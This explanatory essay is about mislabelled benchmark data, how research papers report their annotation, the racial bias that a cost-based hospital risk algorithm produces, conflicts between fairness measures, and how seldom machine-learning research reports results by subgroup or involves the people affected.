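Wrong labels can also make the models that check code look worse than they are. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short programs and say whether each was correct. Under the original labels, the models wrongly rejected 20.3% of correct programs when they also had to explain and fix any fault. Farrag then found that one benchmark's test code never ran its own checks, and that many "correct" programs had real defects. On an audited set of programs with corrected labels, the rate was 5.9%.

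A checker may also be biased toward systems that resemble it. Ten of the 16 SQL systems run on GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as the agent's model. These ten gained 11 points on average from the corrections, while the other six gained 3. But the ten gained about as much when people wrote the corrected queries, so the agent's wording is unlikely to be the main reason for their larger gain.

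### Who labelled the data?

An audit is easier if researchers report how they got their labels. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, checked how often this happens. They drew 200 papers at random from about 26,000 that mentioned machine learning and appeared between 2013 and 2018, in fields from medicine to the humanities. In 141 of them, researchers trained a new classifier, and in 45 of those they apparently collected new labels from people.

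| What a reader might want to know | Papers that don't say (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 19 (42%) |
| Whether the labellers got written instructions | 22 (49%) |
| How many people labelled each item | 31 (69%) |
| How the labellers were trained | 38 (84%) |

Only six papers said that more than one person labelled each item, and three of the six reported how often those people agreed. Five of the 45 linked to their data. With so few papers, the 42% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Geiger and colleagues' own labellers all gave the same first answer only 48% of the time, on average, and the team admits it was tempted to leave such numbers out. They settled the differences by discussion and usually found that someone had missed a detail in the paper.

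Later work on language data shows how fuller reporting can reveal disagreement over labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which covers papers from 2018 to 2025, cites a 2023 study of online abuse as a good example. Three trained people labelled each comment in that study, and they all agreed on whether a comment was an attack only 49.4% of the time.

A careful labeling procedure doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. Two people worked independently on each BIRD example and an expert reviewed the result, but Jin and Zhu still found errors in more than half of the examples they checked.

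## A health-care algorithm, social bias and the people left out

A careful check could catch the label errors in BIRD and ImageNet, but a label can also be recorded correctly and still be the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in commercial software that US hospitals use to decide which patients should get extra care. The choice of label put Black patients at a disadvantage, so the software was socially biased even though its predictions were accurate.

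### Choosing patients by their future costs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to admit the patients who would benefit most, and they assume those are the patients with the greatest needs. Software gives each patient a risk score. The hospital in this study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

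The software calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. This was a common choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. Sicker patients tend to cost more, and insurers record costs in detail.

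Costs measure the care patients receive, which can be less than they need. Suppose one group of patients gets only 80% of the care it needs. A patient in this group who needs $10,000 of care will cost $8,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank this patient below someone from another group who needs $9,000 of care and gets all of it.

Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap of this kind between Black and White patients. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when they had the same specific illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments because of transport, jobs or child care, that Black patients have less trust in the health system, and that doctors may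 treat them differently. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they also had more active chronic conditions, 1.9 against 1.2. Comparing the two groups' average costs would therefore not have revealed the gap.

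### Equal scores, unequal health

If the risk score measures need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally sick on average. To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared each patient's score with their health in the year the score was meant to predict.

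At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, and their laboratory results showed more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Based on earlier clinical research, the difference in blood sugar control alone implies a 30% difference in the death rate.

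The researchers then ran the same test with costs in place of health, and the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The software therefore predicted costs, its label, about equally well for both groups.

A test score could not reveal this problem because the predictions matched the labels well. Rerunning the code or testing at another hospital would not have revealed it either, as long as the testers still compared predictions with costs. Training on more patients would only have made the model predict the lower spending on Black patients more precisely.

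The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure. Doctors can only record illnesses in patients they see, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). Some of their illnesses may be missing from the records, in which case the true gap in health is larger.

### What a better target changed

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients getting additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7% of whom were Black, and replaced healthier White patients in that group with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

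The simulation used the patients' actual health in the coming year, which no software could know in advance. It also replaced White patients only with Black ones, so sick White patients below the cut-off never got a place. The figures describe the patients whom the software selected automatically, not those who eventually enrolled. Later accounts often leave out these details. For example, Ong, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, present the 46.5% as the result of correcting the algorithm. They also write that this one algorithm had been applied to about 200 million people a year, but that figure is the industry's estimate for all tools of its kind.

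Another experiment in the same study gives a better idea of what a new label could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way on two thirds of their data, each with a different label, and tested them on the remaining third. None of the models used race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
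|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%, a large increase but much smaller than the simulated one.

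The table also shows that whether a test could have exposed the problem depends on what it measured. A team that compared the models by the share of total cost they captured would choose the first, while a team that counted chronic conditions would choose the third. But a team that thought to test on chronic conditions would probably have already considered using them as the label.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 article on how health researchers choose what to measure, makes the stronger claim that the cost model would have passed a conventional check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. That is true of a check on the use of care, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias with ordinary statistics by comparing the two groups on a second measure of health.

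The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with costs, keeping the same features and training method. This cut the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction. That result comes from a trial on past data. When the article appeared, they were planning to include improvements like this in a later version of the software.

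Doctors had the final say on many of the patients, but this made little difference to the share who were Black. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their reported p-value is 0.83, so the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

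### Statistical and social bias

Biderman and Scheirer distinguish social bias from statistical bias, which is an imbalance or repeated irregularity in the data, such as far more examples of one class than another.

Statistical and social bias need different remedies. Researchers who compared adults with COVID-19 to children with pneumonia had a statistical problem, which they could have solved by finding scans of adults without COVID-19. The hospital's cost records were complete and correct, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses. Leaving race out of the features did not help because the inequality was in the label, so the remedy was to predict something other than cost.

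Social bias can also get into the list of labels. Biderman and Scheirer describe Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million very small pictures that researchers used to train models to recognise objects. Its creators took the categories automatically from a dictionary-like database of nouns that included racist and misogynistic slurs, then collected matching pictures from the web. More than 1,700 papers had cited the dataset by the time Prabhu and Birhane pointed this out. The creators withdrew it, explaining that the pictures were too many and too small for anyone to check them all.

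### The people nobody asked

Biderman and Scheirer argue that researchers should ask whether they are doing the right research before asking whether they are doing it correctly. They say one reason projects fail at this stage is that researchers don't consult the people affected. A navigation app, for example, affects people who live on quiet streets if it sends heavy traffic past their homes.

Outside review of applied machine learning often comes too late to change a project's design. In most sciences, researchers who study people need an ethics board's approval before they start. Most applied machine learning is exempt because it uses existing data, so peer reviewers may be the first outsiders to look at a project.

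One example is automatic gender recognition, which hundreds of papers claim to do from a person's handwriting, walk or skin texture. According to a count by Keyes, 94.8% of papers on the subject treat gender as having two values and don't acknowledge that transgender people exist. A model built this way can't give a correct answer for some of the people it will be used on, however high its test score. Researchers would have learned this early if they had talked to any of those people.

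Sometimes a model is unnecessary because the people affected can make the decision themselves. After users complained that Twitter's picture-cropping software might be racially biased, the researcher Amy Zhang suggested letting people choose the crop, and Twitter announced changes that gave users more control.

These are examples, and Biderman and Scheirer don't estimate how often stakeholders are left out. The best evidence on the people who build such systems comes from interviews. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who develop AI for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, approving loans and protecting wildlife. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in four African countries.

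The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which an early problem with the data causes larger problems later, often after people have started to use the system. All but four of the 53 had experienced at least one (92%), and 24 had experienced two or more in one project. These totals are not very informative, since most long projects run into some trouble with data. The causes are more interesting:

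| Cause of the cascade | People who reported it (of 53) |
|---|---|
| The physical world differed from the training data, for example because of dust on a lens | 29 (55%) |
| The developers didn't know enough about the field | 23 (43%) |
| Developers and the people collecting the data had conflicting incentives | 17 (32%) |
| Organisations documented their data badly | 11 (21%) |

The second cause most resembles stakeholder neglect. Many developers worked with experts in the field, but mostly to collect data or fix problems, seldom throughout the project. Developers therefore made decisions they weren't qualified to make, such as which data to discard or which values to correct. Several interviewees said that careful work on data takes time and earns little recognition, while a new model can lead to publications and jobs.

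Sambasivan and colleagues found their interviewees partly through professional networks and relied on the interviewees' accounts of their own projects. The percentages therefore describe only these 53 people and don't cover published papers, which other researchers have studied by reading them.

### What influential papers leave out

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and recorded how its authors justified their work.

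| How the paper connects its work to a need in society | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions no such need | 68% |
| Mentions one but doesn't explain the connection | 17% |
| Explains the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Explains it rigorously | 4% |

Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention that the work could do harm, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. Ninety-six emphasised performance, and none referred to justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Two people independently graded 40% of the papers. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, was 0.60 on the papers' connection to society and 0.79 on possible harm.

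Birhane and colleagues chose the papers for their influence, so the percentages may not hold for the average paper. The newest papers are from 2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work.

Many researchers would reply that a paper about a method has no particular application and therefore nothing to discuss. NeurIPS partly accepts this. Its current checklist asks whether a paper discusses possible benefits and harms to society, but also says that the conference expects many papers to be foundational research not tied to an application. Authors can answer that the question does not apply if they explain why. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) does this, explaining that the work has no obvious or direct link to harm.

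The reply is convincing for some of the 100 papers. One presents a faster way to do a geometric calculation useful in many kinds of model, and a paragraph on its effects on society would be guesswork. The reply is much less convincing for the papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces or generating video. None of these mentioned surveillance or faked videos, though both dangers were well known. The 98% therefore mixes omissions that matter with others that don't, and Birhane and colleagues don't say how many papers fall into each group.

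Requiring a broader-impact statement doesn't guarantee a useful one, either. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), citing a study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, reports that these statements often remain vague and don't address negative consequences.

The same defence doesn't work for applied research, because a paper on predicting which patients will develop an infection has already named its application and the people it concerns.

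### Results by sex, age and race

Birhane and colleagues point out that nearly all papers measure performance as an average that weights every case equally. In medicine, this can hide poor results for a small group. The obvious precaution is to report results separately by sex, age and race.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, checked how often researchers report on demographic subgroups when they test commercial software that reads medical images. They found 545 studies of 252 products. Researchers gave the number of patients by sex, age or race in 392 studies (72%), but also reported how well the software worked for each of those groups in only 77 (14%).

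Race was reported least often. Only 45 studies gave the number of patients of each race or ethnicity, and eight of those also gave results for each group. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to include results by group, and manufacturer funding made no clear difference.

Walston and colleagues also calculated how much a product's results could differ between groups of patients without changing its average. Studies of one popular chest X-ray product reported that it found 84% of cases on average. If women made up 47% of patients with the disease and all the missed cases were women, the software would find every case in men but only 66% of those in women. It could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of patients with the disease and still average 84%. These are the worst possible outcomes, and the true gaps are probably much smaller, but a reader who has only the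 average can't rule them out.

Some datasets are too small to compare groups, so missing comparisons aren't always due to neglect. To measure a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, a tuberculosis study needs at least 139 infected patients of each sex. If one patient in ten has the disease, that means about 2,800 patients in total, and one of the studies had 1,232. Walston and colleagues suspect that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets are too small to compare the sexes. Reporting results for very small groups could also do harm, because chance differences would look like bias.

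Other recent reviews cover narrower fields. Ong and colleagues reviewed studies of eye disease published between June 2020 and June 2023, checking only whether researchers described their patients. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) searched influential papers on heart disease and COVID-19 for fairness measures, which compare a model's errors between groups. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) covers care for people with serious illnesses, and *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* (2026) covers infections after surgery. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (2026) covers language models that read reports on breast cancer.

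| Field | Studies | What the reviewers looked for | Studies that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software for medical images | 545 | Patient numbers and results for the same groups | 77 (14%) |
| Eye disease | 268 | The patients' sex | 122 (46%) |
| Eye disease | 268 | The patients' race, ethnicity or ancestry | 96 (36%) |
| Palliative care | 121 | Results by group, or a step to reduce bias | 8 (7%) |
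| Heart disease and COVID-19 | 45 | A fairness measure | 0 |
| Infection after a hip fracture | 17 | A method for making the model fair | 0 |
| Language models for breast cancer reports | 9 | A full account of how the researchers dealt with fairness | 1 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because reporting how many patients were women is much easier than showing that a model works equally well for women and men. The counts can also miss other precautions. In the 45 papers on heart disease and COVID-19, for example, nobody evaluated a fairness measure, but researchers in eight of them built separate models for men and women.

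*Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (2025) found that none of the studies it reviewed reported involving patients or the public, and 98% did not report on possible health inequalities. Of the nine studies on breast cancer reports, only one mentioned patient involvement.

Machine learning is not unusual in rarely reporting patient involvement. *Patient Bridge Role*, an article on involving patients in research, cites a study of 3,000 health papers from 2020, of which 79.4% reported none. The *BMJ* group's journals require a statement on patient involvement, and about 40% of these statements report that it took place, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials. Some papers in other journals may therefore have involved patients without reporting it, but most authors reported no involvement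 even when a statement was required.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Researchers who want to report on fairness have to choose a measure, and some measures are incompatible. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains the best-known conflict, over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused the score of racial discrimination because it did not satisfy "equalised odds", which requires a model to have the same recall and the same false-alarm rate in every group. The manufacturer, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning a given prediction was right equally often for each group.

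Both statements can be true. Suppose the loan group's model finds 80% of defaults and wrongly flags 5% of good loans in each of two neighbourhoods, so it satisfies equalised odds.

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaults | 100 | 300 |
| Defaults flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Good loans flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 87% |

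A flag isn't equally reliable in every neighbourhood, so the model isn't calibrated. Making the flags equally reliable would require changing the recall or the false-alarm rate in one neighbourhood, which would break equalised odds. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved that no model can satisfy both calibration and equalised odds, except in special cases such as perfect predictions or equal default rates across groups.

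Researchers therefore have to decide which errors matter most for the intended use. Obermeyer and colleagues chose a form of calibration because hospitals act on the score, so patients with equal scores should have equal needs.

In their case, however, the choice of label mattered more than the choice of measure. The software passed the calibration test when they compared its scores with costs but failed when they compared them with health. Loftus and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy calibration or equalised odds and still preserve a bias that is already in the label. If the manufacturer had reported calibration by race using its own label, the results would have been reassuring. Reviewers who count fairness measures can't tell from the count whether the measures would have caught a problem like this one.

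### Does asking people change the result?

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed a developer who had built a model in India to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed its predictions. The developers discussed this with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The model could have sent the understaffed patrols to the wrong places and left other areas open to poachers. A test on data with the same gaps would not have revealed the problem.

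*Using Arts-Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (2026) mentions two cases from medicine. In one, patients influenced the moral trade-offs when a community redesigned a flawed algorithm for allocating kidney transplants. In the other, a project on severe mental illness, the people consulted moved the research towards models whose predictions can be explained.

These are individual successes, and projects where consultation changed nothing are less likely to be written up. The evidence is better for clinical trials. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, involving patients can help researchers choose relevant outcomes, recruit participants and improve the design. The mistake in the cost model was its choice of outcome. For AI that supports clinical decisions, systematic evidence on how developers apply participatory approaches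 is limited, according to *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026). None of this research compares similar machine-learning projects with and without consultation.

It also matters whom researchers consult. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (2026) reviews cancer tools that developers designed with the people concerned. Clinicians took part in 25 of about 40 studies, family members and other caregivers in ten, and policymakers in four. Biderman and Scheirer warn of "participation-washing", in which researchers consult people for appearances and don't change their plans.

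Consulting patients about the cost model might not have been enough, since a patient can't see that someone else with the same score is healthier. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. An expert on health inequality could have told the developers this before they chose a label. The hospital's doctors saw the patients and could override the software, but they became involved only after that choice, and the patients they enrolled differed little from a random selection at the same scores.
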